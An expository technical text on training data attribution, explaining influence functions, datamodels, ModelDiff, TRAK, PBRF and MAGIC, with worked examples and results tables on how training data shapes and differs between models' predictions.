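A training photograph can also have a large influence because the network gives its label a relatively low probability. The lowest was 77%, for a photograph containing both a dog and a fish, and the next lowest was 90%. The factor $g$ was therefore 0.23 for that photograph and at most 0.10 for every other one, whatever the test image. A high position in a list of influential photographs can reflect this low probability as well as any relation to the test fish.

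### How much the comparison supports

The two models agreed on one prediction, which is much weaker than having equal accuracy. The network labelled 591 of 600 test photographs correctly, but Koh and Liang give no score for the support vector machine. It compares raw pixels, so it probably did worse on photographs this varied. Even if it labelled only 420 (70%) correctly, the network would have labelled at least 411 of those correctly too, so the researchers would have had plenty of photographs to choose from. The experiment illustrates well how two models can reach one correct answer differently, but it doesn't show how two equally accurate models differ.

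They displayed the results for a single photograph, and another might have given different results. Brinkman and Larsson Hörkén (2018), in *Finding Influential Examples in Deep Learning Models*, studied a convolutional network's predictions for two handwritten 6s. For the 6 that the network labelled correctly, training images of 6s had more influence than images of any other digit. For the 6 that it mistook for a 2, influence differed little between digits. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that the accuracy of influence estimates also depends on which test input the investigator chooses.

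Koh and Liang's network avoids some of the problems of deep networks because only its top layer was trainable. However, it has more features than training photographs, and Rubinstein and Hopkins found that ordinary influence estimates can be much too small and in the wrong order in that situation. So the two photographs at the top of the network's list may not be the two whose removal would matter most. The broad difference between the models is better supported, since it appears across the whole plot and follows from how each model measures similarity.

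Influence identifies which training photographs affected a prediction, but not which parts of them mattered, so it cannot establish the conclusion about clownfish on its own. Two helpful photographs of clownfish are consistent with a network that depends on the stripes, the colour orange or the sea anemones where clownfish live. An investigator could distinguish these possibilities by recolouring the test fish or replacing its background and checking whether the network's answer changes.

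The two models also differed in both their features and their type of classifier. The network applied logistic regression to features learned in earlier training, while the support vector machine applied an RBF kernel to raw pixels. An RBF machine trained on Inception's features would measure distance between those features, so its most helpful photographs might well have been clownfish too. Without that third model, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the features and how much from the type of classifier.

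Those features came from data that the influence calculation left out. University of Pennsylvania lecture slides on the experiment list ImageNet as the network's training data. ImageNet's standard 1,000 categories include anemone fish (another name for clownfish) and more than a hundred dog breeds, so the frozen layers had learned to distinguish clownfish from other animals before Koh and Liang trained the top layer. The 1,800 photographs also came from ImageNet, so the frozen layers may have learned from some of them.

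Removing a clownfish from the 1,800 photographs and retraining the top layer would not change what the network's frozen layers had already learned. The support vector machine had no earlier training, so the 1,800 photographs were all its data. A fuller comparison would also trace the network's prediction to the photographs used to train its frozen layers. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in language models. It extends influence functions to trace the predictions of a model adapted to a new task back to its original training data, where the model acquired most of its knowledge.

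## How can two training procedures be compared through their training data?

Researchers compare two training procedures by using each to train thousands of models on random subsets of the same data, then estimating how much the models' predictions depend on each training example. Where the two sets of estimates differ, one procedure's models may use a feature that the other's don't. Researchers can check this by adding the suspected feature to test images.

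### Why compare procedures and not single models

Many developers randomly crop and flip their training photographs, a practice known as data augmentation. To test whether augmentation changes what a classifier depends on, a developer can train many networks with it and many without, then compare the averages of the two groups. Averaging removes most of the effect of the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues' copies of a single network disagreed on 16% of ordinary test images when only the seed differed, so one network trained with augmentation and one trained without would probably differ even if augmentation had no effect.

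The developer is then comparing two learning algorithms. A learning algorithm is the whole procedure that turns a training set into a model. *MAGIC* (2025), which describes a method for tracing predictions to training data, counts everything in the training setup except the data as part of the algorithm, including settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step).

The averaged result describes only how a procedure's models tend to behave. A particular network may behave differently, so someone who has to approve that network would still need to test it.

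### How to build a datamodel

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, predict a model's output on one test example from nothing but a list of the training examples that went into it. They call the formula that does this a datamodel. To build one for a test photograph $x$, they

1. draw a random subset of the training set, for example half of it;
2. train a new model on that subset from scratch;
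3. record the model's output on $x$;
4. repeat this many times, then fit a linear formula to the results.

They record the margin as the output, which is the model's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any wrong label. Recording only whether the answer was correct would discard information about the model's confidence, and a linear formula fits a yes-or-no outcome badly.

If $S'$ is the subset and $f(x,S')$ the resulting margin, the formula is

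$$f(x,S')\approx\theta_0+\sum_{j\in S'}\theta_j$$

Each training example $j$ has one weight, $\theta_j$, which counts only if the example is in the subset. To find the weights from $m$ subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$, the researchers minimise

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\theta_0+\sum_{j\in S_i}\theta_j-f(x,S_i)\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$$

The first part is the average squared error of the predictions. The second is a penalty that sets many of the weights to exactly zero, because the researchers assume that a prediction depends on only some of the training examples. They choose the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, by checking predictions on models they left out of the fit.

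The two small regression models P and Q from earlier show the procedure at work. Trained on all three examples A, B and C, both output 2/3 at the test point $(1,1)$. Trained on two examples at a time, they give:

| Training subset | Output of P | Output of Q |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A and C | 0.6 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.6 |

Several linear formulas fit each column exactly, and a very weak penalty selects the one with the smallest weights. For P, that formula is 1, minus 0.4 if the subset contains A. The formula for Q is the same, with B in place of A. Both predict 0.6 for the full training set, a little below the actual 0.67. So the datamodels predict the same output for P and Q but attribute it to entirely different examples.

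A datamodel weight resembles an influence but measures a different effect. The influence function starts from one trained model and estimates the effect of slightly changing an example's weight in training. A datamodel weight summarises the average effect of including the example at all, across many smaller training sets and many seeds. The signs also differ, because a positive weight here means that the example raises the margin, whereas a positive influence on the loss means that it raises the loss.

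Photographs require far more training runs than P and Q do. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of its 50,000 training photographs. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, and a machine with eight processors could train 40,000 a day. The researchers used the same networks for every test photograph, since recording one more output from a trained network takes very little computation.

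On new random halves, the predicted margins had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the actual margins, averaged over repeated training. Predicting the effect of a deliberately chosen training set is harder, because such a set is very unlike a random half. The researchers used the weights to pick training photographs whose removal should make the model misclassify a given test photograph. For about half of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, removing fewer than 200 training photographs (0.4% of the training set) was enough. Giving wrong labels to 35 well-chosen training photographs had the same effect.

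### Why datamodels of different models can be compared

If two procedures learn from the same training set, a researcher can compare their datamodels entry by entry without knowing anything about the models' internals, because entries in the same position correspond to the same training example. A researcher cannot compare parameters this way, because the thousandth parameter of one network has no particular relation to the thousandth parameter of another, and a decision tree has no such parameters.

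The same approach could therefore extend the comparison of Koh and Liang's neural network and support vector machine from one photograph of a fish to all 600 test photographs.

### ModelDiff

In *ModelDiff*, Shah, Park and colleagues (2023) use datamodels to find features that one procedure's models use and the other's do not. They start without a hypothesis about the difference, then test a candidate feature by adding it to test images. The feature distinguishes the procedures if adding it changes the predictions of one procedure's models on average but barely changes the predictions of the other's.

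The method first computes two datamodels for every test image, one for each procedure, and scales each to a length of 1. This removes differences in the overall size of the margins, leaving only the pattern of dependence on the training data.

It then subtracts from the first datamodel the part it shares with the second. Take a training set of three examples, where the first procedure's datamodel is $a=(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$ and the second's is $b=(0.8,\,0,\,0.6)$. Both depend heavily on the first example. To measure the overlap, multiply matching entries and add up the products:

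$$a\cdot b=0.8\times0.8+0.6\times0+0\times0.6=0.64$$

For vectors of length 1, this is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The shared part is $0.64\,b=(0.512,\,0,\,0.384)$, which leaves

$$a-0.64\,b=(0.288,\;0.6,\;-0.384)$$

Shah and colleagues call this remainder the residual datamodel. Each entry means little on its own, because the subtraction guarantees only that the remainder as a whole is at right angles to $b$ (here, $0.288\times0.8-0.384\times0.6=0$). The first entry is not zero, even though both procedures depend equally on that example, and the third is negative, even though the first procedure gives that example no weight. Taken as a whole, the remainder is a direction in which the first procedure's datamodel extends and the second's does not.

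The remainder for a single image may be mostly noise, so the method looks for directions that recur across the whole test set. It uses principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions along which a collection of vectors varies most. Each direction is a weighted list of training examples. If the datamodels predict outputs perfectly, a researcher can use them to calculate how much each procedure's outputs would change if the training examples were sampled more or less often according to those weights. A useful direction has a large effect on one procedure's outputs and a small effect on the other's.

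For each direction, the method collects the test images whose remainders align with it most closely. A person then looks at the images and guesses what they have in common. Shah and colleagues compared each group with random images of the same class, and also looked at the training images that mattered much more to one procedure than to the other. For one task they tried CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. It returned words such as "yellow" and "lemon" for one group and "florists" and "faces" for another, which were close to what the researchers had seen.

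Finally, they added the suspected feature to every test image and measured how much the probability of the label changed, averaged over 500 models from each procedure. This step protects against a wrong guess, since an irrelevant feature would have little effect.

### Spider webs, yellow patches and rectangles

Shah and colleagues tried the method on three common training choices. The first was data augmentation, which they tested on Living17, a collection of photographs of 17 kinds of animal. The second was pre-training, in which a network learned from ImageNet before it learned Waterbirds, a set of photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land and water.

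The third choice concerned the optimiser, the program that adjusts the parameters. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, and a high learning rate turns that noise into larger random movements of the parameters. On CIFAR-10, the researchers compared noisy training (a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256) with less noisy training (a learning rate of 0.02 and batches of 1,024). For each procedure, they trained between 50,000 and 120,000 models to compute the datamodels.

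The size of an effect depends on the strength of the edit. For the spider web, the 2022 preprint of *ModelDiff* reports increases of 11, 13 and 15 percentage points in different places, but it gives an exact strength only for the first. The effects below all have a stated strength.

| Procedures compared | Average accuracy | Edit to the test images | Change in average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
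| With and without augmentation (Living17) | 89% and 81% | Spider web over the whole image at 30% opacity | "Spider": up 11 points and up 1 point |
| With and without pre-training (Waterbirds) | 89% and about 64% | Yellow square, 40 pixels wide | "Landbird": down, and up 12 points |
| Noisy and quiet training (CIFAR-10) | 93% and 89% | Pair of high-contrast rectangles, 8 pixels wide | "Truck": up 2 points and up 7 points |

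Each comparison also produced a second feature. Yellow polka dots at 30% opacity raised the probability of "salamander" by 14 points with augmentation and 2 points without. A small black-and-white patch raised "dog" by 14 points after quiet training and 9 after noisy training, a difference of degree. Pre-training removed one shortcut but introduced another, since pasting a human face into the background raised "landbird" by up to 4 points in pre-trained networks and had no significant effect on the others.

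Perhaps the most surprising result is that augmentation made networks depend more on the web while also raising accuracy by eight points. One plausible reason is that a random crop of a spider photograph sometimes contains little except web but keeps the label "spider". Consistent with this explanation, networks became more sensitive to both the web and the dots when the researchers allowed smaller crops in training.

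Stronger edits widened the gap between the procedures in all three comparisons, which makes it less likely that the effects come from a quirk of one patch. Both kinds of model saw the same edited images, so general damage to the images is also an unlikely explanation, unless one kind is more sensitive to such damage.

However, the two procedures differed in accuracy in all three comparisons, by 4 points on CIFAR-10, 8 on Living17 and about 25 on Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, the networks without pre-training were right only 5.7% of the time on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 63.9% for the pre-trained ones. Checking the scores for each combination would have revealed that the two procedures behaved differently. Taken alone, these results show that training choices change which features a model uses, but not that equally accurate models use different features.

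### Restricting the comparison to images on which the procedures agree

Shah and colleagues also ran an analysis that comes much closer to the case of equal predictions. For each test image, they found the answer that each procedure's models gave most often. They then repeated the search for directions using only the images on which these two answers matched, so comparing those answers would show no difference between the procedures.

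The directions survived. The table shows the cosine between each original direction and the one found on the agreeing images alone.

| Comparison | Feature | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Spider web | 0.999 |
| Augmentation | Polka dots | 0.998 |
| Pre-training | Yellow | 0.977 |
| Pre-training | Human face | 0.740 |
| Optimiser settings | Black-and-white texture | 0.998 |
| Optimiser settings | Rectangles | 0.999 |

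Two unrelated directions among thousands of training examples would have a cosine near zero, so even 0.740 is a close match. But the highest figures are less impressive than they look, because the restriction probably removed only a small part of the CIFAR-10 test set. Models with accuracies of 93% and 89% can disagree on at most 18% of images, and removing a few images can hardly change the main directions in the rest. Waterbirds is a harder test because the accuracies were so far apart that many more images could be removed. The cosines there were lower, especially for the face.

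The agreement also covers only the most common answer, so individual models may have answered differently. Because a datamodel predicts a margin, part of what the method detects may be a difference in confidence. Despite these limits, this is good evidence that two procedures can lead to the same label while depending on different training examples.

The cosine between whole datamodels also gives a rough overall measure of similarity. By this measure, two networks of different sizes pre-trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, were more alike on Waterbirds than networks of the same size with and without pre-training. On CIFAR-10, narrowing a network changed its datamodels less than changing the optimiser settings did.

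### A cheaper estimate

Few people can train 50,000 networks to answer one question. Shah and colleagues found that datamodels computed from 5,000 networks trained on Waterbirds had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with those computed from 50,000, but 5,000 is still a lot of networks to train when the model is large.

*TRAK* (2023) describes a method that replaces most of the retraining with gradients. It trains a small number of models on random subsets of the data. Small changes to a trained model's parameters change its output almost in proportion, so the method treats the model as a linear classifier and uses the gradient for each example as that example's list of features. This list is very long for a large network, so the method multiplies it by a table of random numbers, which makes it much shorter while roughly preserving how similar any two examples are. It then estimates influence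 from the short lists, as for an ordinary linear classifier, and averages the results over the models.

Barez and colleagues describe the results as comparable in quality to those of datamodels, with much less computation. The output also has one entry for each training example, so it could replace datamodels in ModelDiff.

Researchers usually judge such methods by the linear datamodeling score. They draw new random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and rank the subsets by each model's actual output on a test example. They rank the subsets again by the outputs that the attribution scores predict. The linear datamodeling score is the correlation between the two rankings, averaged over test examples, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Scores for TRAK are often between 0.1 and 0.5.

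### Small and large language models

ModelDiff found differences between training procedures. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) asked whether developers can use a small, cheap language model to predict how a change in the training data would affect a large one. It found that models of very different sizes respond to their training data in much the same way.

Researchers assembled ten training sets. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, books or scientific papers, and four came from automatic selection methods. On each set they trained a model with 57 million parameters and another with 760 million, which took 175 times as much computation to train. They then measured both models' losses on six collections of test text and checked how closely the large model's loss followed the small one's across the ten training sets.

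The measure was $R^2$, the share of the variation in one loss that a straight-line fit to the other explains. It was 0.99 on C4, a collection of web text, and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending for a passage, and 0.97 on two other tests, LAMBADA and TriviaQA. The relation held on HellaSwag even for small models that did no better than random guessing, so a model can respond to data much as a more capable one does even when it can't yet perform the task.

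The correlation was weaker on the Pile, a mixed collection of text (0.89), and much weaker on SQuAD, a test of questions about short passages (0.65). With models of 40 million parameters, which used 370 times less computation than the large ones, it fell on both SQuAD and TriviaQA. Results for individual questions were also less consistent than the averages. Results for the two sizes changed together on most HellaSwag items but on far fewer SQuAD items.

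These findings are compatible with ModelDiff's because the two studies changed different things. Khaddaj and colleagues replaced whole training sets, while Shah and colleagues looked at weights for single training images. Switching from Wikipedia to computer code would probably affect any language model's ability to answer questions about history, whichever articles it depended on. Also, a high $R^2$ means only that the two losses rise and fall together. $R^2$ would be the same whether the large model responded half as strongly as the small one or twice as strongly.

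Khaddaj and colleagues looked at individual examples in image classifiers. They used TRAK on narrow versions of a network to predict how the widest version would respond to changes in its training data. On ImageNet, the linear datamodeling score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the narrow network was a thousand times smaller. For a photograph of a great white shark, the helpful and harmful training photographs were largely the same across networks of three widths. The helpful ones included great white sharks, and the harmful ones included tiger sharks.

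A score of 0.21 is low, which the researchers attribute to the limits of current methods and to randomness in training. Estimates this rough could hide real differences between a narrow network and a wide one, but they are still good enough for some purposes. Khaddaj and colleagues used small language models to choose training text for the 760-million-parameter model, and the benefit over random text shrank only when the small model's computation fell to about a quarter of the large one's.

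### When the architecture differs

The image classifiers in that study differed in width but shared a design. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) also changed the design in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*. They wanted to know whether an outsider who cannot inspect a company's model could train a substitute on the same data and use it to trace the original model's predictions back to that data.

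The researchers' target model was a ResNet-9 that distinguishes cats from dogs, trained on 5,000 small photographs. They retrained it on 50 random subsets to measure how it responds to changes in the data. Then they computed TRAK scores on each substitute model and checked how well those scores predicted the target's outputs. They also trained a second version of each substitute to imitate the target's output probabilities, a technique called distillation.

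| Substitute | Parameters | Score, ordinary training | Score, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, same as the target | 4.8 million | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-9, narrower | 1.2 million | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-9, deeper | 11.0 million | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Tiny ResNet | 0.07 million | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.27 million | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 0.10 | 0.11 |
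| Network without convolutions | 0.20 million | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Similarity of design mattered more than size. The deeper ResNet-9 scored nearly three times as high as the ResNet-18, though the two have almost the same number of parameters. The tiny network, with 1.5% of the target's parameters, also scored higher than the ResNet-18.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed that distillation had brought the substitutes' output probabilities on the test photographs closer to the target's, but the substitutes' scores, shown in the last column, hardly changed. Three of the seven fell slightly, though the tiny network's drop was too small to show in the table. Making a model's outputs more like another's did not make its training-data scores a much better guide to how the other model depends on its data.

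A low score could mean that the ResNet-18 depends on different photographs from the ResNet-9, or that TRAK estimates the ResNet-18's own dependence badly. To find out which, someone would have to retrain the ResNet-18 on the same subsets and check its TRAK scores against its own outputs.

In another experiment from the same study, TRAK scores computed on untrained networks with random parameters still predicted the trained networks' outputs better than chance. For the language model GPT-2, scores computed before it was trained further on a set of Wikipedia articles predicted the results of that training slightly better than scores computed afterwards, at 0.18 against 0.16. These scores must therefore partly measure a resemblance between examples that can be detected with an untrained network of the same design. Two models could have similar lists of influential examples for that reason alone,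 whatever each had learned.

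## When does a difference in influence reflect a real difference between models?

Two models can appear to depend on different training examples because the influence estimates are wrong, because the models had different random seeds, or because the investigator used a different attribution method for each. The investigator has to rule out all three before concluding that two training procedures make models depend on the data differently. Even then, the difference only shows how the models would have turned out with other training data, not how they compute their predictions.

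### Estimates that fail in deeper networks

Koh and Liang checked their estimates against retraining in only one deep network, which had about 2,600 parameters. In 2020, Basu and colleagues found that the estimates often do not work in other networks.

They began with Iris, a small collection of flower measurements, because a network for this task is small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, so no errors could come from approximating it. They took the test flower with the highest loss and compared the estimated and actual effects of the most influential sixth of the training flowers. The rank correlation between the two was 0.97 when training included a penalty on large weights and 0.51 when it did not. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and it also fell considerably in a network with eight layers. On ImageNet, even the results of retraining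 were noisy, so there was no reliable standard for judging the estimates.

### What the estimates do match

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) replied in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining. They divided the mismatch between influence estimates and the effect of retraining into five parts.

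| Source of the mismatch | How it arises |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining from the original starting values can end at a different minimum from training that continues from the finished model |
| Proximity gap | Damping holds the parameters close to those of the finished model, while retraining lets them move freely |
| Non-convergence gap | If training stopped early, retraining to a minimum also changes the model by training it for longer |
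| Linearisation error | The influence formula assumes that the model's response is a straight line |
| Solver error | The program only approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient |

They then defined a quantity that excludes the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps, called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes where the parameters would go if the finished model had to do worse on one training example while keeping its other predictions nearly the same. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped and $f(\theta,x_i)$ the model's output for training input $x_i$. For a training example $z$, the PBRF is

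$$\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\,f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)\;-\;\epsilon L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the weight taken away from $z$, so $\epsilon = 1/n$ corresponds to removing $z$. The first term penalises changes in the outputs for the training examples. The second favours a higher loss on $z$, which reverses the effect of training on it. The third penalises distance from the old parameters, and $\lambda$ is the damping.

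The penalty $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence. If $\ell_i(y)$ is the loss on example $i$ when the output is $y$, and $y^s$ is the finished model's output, then

$$D_i(y,y^s)=\ell_i(y)-\ell_i(y^s)-\nabla\ell_i(y^s)^{\top}(y-y^s)$$

For half the squared error, this penalty simplifies to $\tfrac12(y-y^s)^2$. It does not include the correct label, so it compares the new output only with the old one. The finished model therefore counts as fully trained, even if more training would have lowered its loss.

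The small regression model P from earlier has a weight of 0.67 when fully trained on examples A, B and C, and a weight of 1 when fully trained without A. If training on all three stops early, at a weight of 0.6, retraining to the minimum without A raises the weight by 0.4. But some of that rise would have happened even with A included, because further training would have brought the weight to 0.67. With no damping, the PBRF gives a weight of 0.8, and the difference between 0.8 and 1 is the non-convergence gap. The influence formula gives 0.67, and the difference between 0.67 and 0.8 is linearisation error. The linearisation error is large here because A supplies two thirds of the curvature, which a single example rarely does in a large data set.

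Bae and colleagues measured all five parts of the mismatch in models ranging from logistic regression to a small language model. In the neural networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps caused most of it. For most networks, linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. The table shows how well influence estimates correlated with three other calculations of the change in test loss, for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST.

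| Network | Retraining from the original starting values | Continuing from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network with two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The researchers removed only 20 images per network, one at a time, so most of the correlations with retraining are indistinguishable from zero. The correlations with the PBRF are far too high to be due to chance, although LeNet's rank correlation was only 0.52.

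This result is consistent with the finding that influence functions predict retraining badly, but it shows that the calculation is accurate for a narrower purpose. The PBRF describes how a finished network would respond to a small change from its present state, which may well be what someone comparing two networks wants to know. These estimates do not reliably tell a developer whether deleting a photograph and retraining will correct a mistake.

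### Changing only the seed

Two accurate lists of influential examples can differ because of the random seed. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) trained small convolutional networks on 1,000 images to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They scored the influence of every training image on each of 200 test images, then measured how well the scores correlated between networks that differed in a single setting.

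| What differed between the networks | Leave-one-out retraining | Influence functions | Cosine between gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Order of the training data | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| Batch size | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

The leave-one-out column is free of the usual estimation error, because the researchers removed each image and retrained the network from the same starting values. Yet the effects measured in one network barely predicted those in another. On a second task, telling the letters A and B apart, no correlation for leave-one-out retraining or influence functions exceeded 0.02.

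These tasks are easy, with accuracies between 95% and 100%, so removing one image probably has a tiny effect that chance variation can easily hide. The most influential images were also somewhat more consistent across networks than the correlations suggest. When two networks differed only in their starting values, the most influential 10% of images for each overlapped by 19% for leave-one-out retraining and 26% for influence functions, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

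The last column comes from a simpler method that measures the angle between the gradients for two images. It was the most stable of the three methods but among the worst at finding training images that someone had tampered with, so stability alone is not a reason to trust a method.

K and Søgaard also noticed that small changes in damping altered the influence scores considerably. Anyone comparing two models should use the same damping for both and check whether the difference in influence remains when the damping changes.

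In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) tested whether individual effects can be distinguished from this noise. They trained ten networks with each training image and ten without it, and took the last five saved versions of each network. They calculated a p-value for every pair of training and test images. If the training images had no effect, the p-values would average about 0.5.

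For 150 digit images, the average was 0.03 when only the batches varied and 0.33 when the starting values varied. For 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, the averages were 0.49 and 0.69, so the typical pair had no detectable effect. In each experiment, a few pairs had a consistent effect across seeds, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend relying on attribution only for such pairs.

### Attribution over a distribution of models

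Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat the randomness as part of what attribution should describe. Training on a data set $\mathcal D$ many times with different seeds gives many outputs for the same test input. Let $P_{\mathcal D}$ be the distribution of those outputs, and $P_{\mathcal D\setminus z}$ the distribution after removing example $z$. The distributional influence of $z$ is

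$$\text{DistInf}(z)=\Delta\big(P_{\mathcal D}\,\|\,P_{\mathcal D\setminus z}\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is any chosen measure of the difference between two distributions. It might be the change in the mean or the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

The choice of measure can change which example counts as most influential. In a small regression task, removing one point shifted the average prediction most. Removing the point next to it shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between seeds. A method that compares only averages would have ranked the second point too low.

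Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large data set shifts the distribution too little to detect with a few training runs. Suppose outputs vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing an example lowers the average by 0.01. An experimenter would need about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it for that shift to be twice its standard error.

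They also give a new justification for influence functions that doesn't assume the loss has a single minimum. They differentiate through each step of a training run to find how the final parameters depend on an example's weight. They prove that, under certain conditions, the result approaches the influence formula as training continues, apart from movements in directions where the loss is flat. In a test on concrete-strength data, the correlation between the two calculations reached about 0.9 late in training.

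### Comparing two seeds of the same procedure first

If seeds alone can make two lists differ, a difference between lists from two training procedures is evidence about the procedures only if it is larger than the difference between lists from different seeds of the same procedure. An investigator should measure that variation between seeds first.

The numbers below are invented. Each is the average correlation between two networks' lists of influence scores, for networks trained with or without data augmentation.

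| Networks compared (invented data) | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| The same network, with influence calculated twice | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Two without augmentation, different seeds | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two with augmentation, different seeds | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| One with augmentation and one without | 0.58 | 0.31 |

The top row shows that randomness in the calculation accounts for little of the disagreement. In the first scenario, networks trained with the same procedure agree hardly any better than networks trained with different ones, so the correlation of 0.58 between procedures is little evidence that augmentation changes what networks depend on. In the second scenario, the correlation between networks trained with different procedures is about half that between networks trained with the same one, so augmentation probably does change what they depend on.

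If each network's list is its procedure's average list plus independent noise, the correlation between the two average lists is roughly the correlation across procedures divided by $\sqrt{0.60\times0.64}\approx0.62$. This gives 0.94 in the first scenario and 0.50 in the second.

To check whether the gap could be due to chance, the investigator could train ten networks with each procedure, then randomly reassign the labels "with" and "without" among all 20 and recalculate the gap many times. If random labels rarely produce a gap as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The investigator should shuffle whole networks rather than pairs because the 100 pairs across procedures come from only 20 networks and so are not independent.

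Averaging each procedure's scores over several seeds also reduces the noise. If lists from two seeds have a correlation of $r$, averages over two separate groups of $k$ seeds have a correlation of about

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

When $r$ is 0.60, averaging over ten seeds raises the correlation to 0.94. When $r$ is 0.04, as for leave-one-out retraining in the digit experiment, averaging over 100 seeds raises it only to 0.81. ModelDiff removes most of this noise by averaging over thousands of models.

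The control is for conclusions about procedures. Two networks that differ only in their seed may really depend on different examples, which matters to someone choosing between them. That choice requires an estimator accurate enough for individual models.

### Different methods, different lists

An investigator can also get different lists from a single model by using different attribution methods. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods for language models. The methods belong to four families:

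- Gradient methods, which include influence functions, compare the gradients for two texts.
- Internal-state methods compare the numbers that the model computes while processing each text.
- Embedding methods use a separate model to judge how similar the texts are in meaning.
- Lexical methods count shared words.

The researchers adapted each of seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to five data sets. For each of the resulting 35 models, they compared the methods' scores on 1,000 training documents. Rank correlations were low between families of methods and negligible between gradient and embedding methods.

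They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between lexical and embedding methods. Even within the gradient family, accuracy for one pair of methods was only 56% on a general set of instructions and answers.

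Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods with low rank correlations may still agree on which of two documents matters more. Their test is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because they fitted a separate prediction formula for each test text, and the formula could reverse a method's scores. For one text, 75% accuracy could mean that two methods order three quarters of the pairs the same way or three quarters the opposite way. They found high accuracy but negligible average rank correlation between influence functions and simpler gradient methods, which is what would happen if the methods mostly agreed on some texts and mostly disagreed on others.

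The study does not compare any method with retraining, so it cannot show which method is right. It does show that using a different method on each of two identical models could produce a large difference in measured influence. Some methods also cannot detect a real difference between models. Lexical methods use only the texts, and embedding methods use an outside model, so for a fixed test text and training set, both give the same scores whichever model is being studied.

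### How accurate the best estimators are

Methods for estimating influence can be compared by checking them against retraining, and by that standard the best recent ones are far more accurate than earlier ones. *MAGIC* describes a method that computes exactly how much each training example influences one prediction in one particular training run. The method fixes the starting values, the order of the data and every other random choice, so the final model depends only on the weights of the training examples. It then works backwards from the test loss through every training step, adding up the effects of each example's weight.

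If $f$ is the test loss and $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$, the predicted change from removing a group $S$ is

$$-\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

The researchers removed random groups containing 1% of the training data and retrained the models. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier method. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

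The calculation has to run separately for each test example, and each run takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Explaining all 600 photographs in the fish-and-dog test would take as much compute as 1,800 to 3,000 training runs for each model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to reduce this compute by having each backward calculation measure a weighted combination of many test examples. They tested the original method and their own on 500 test examples, using a ResNet-9 and a language model with 92 million parameters adapted to TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The table gives the rank correlations with retraining.

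| Backward calculations for 500 test examples | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | TinyStories, 1% removed | TinyStories, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

An estimator as accurate as MAGIC lets an investigator largely rule out estimation error when two particular networks have very different lists. Estimates that take less compute leave much more doubt.

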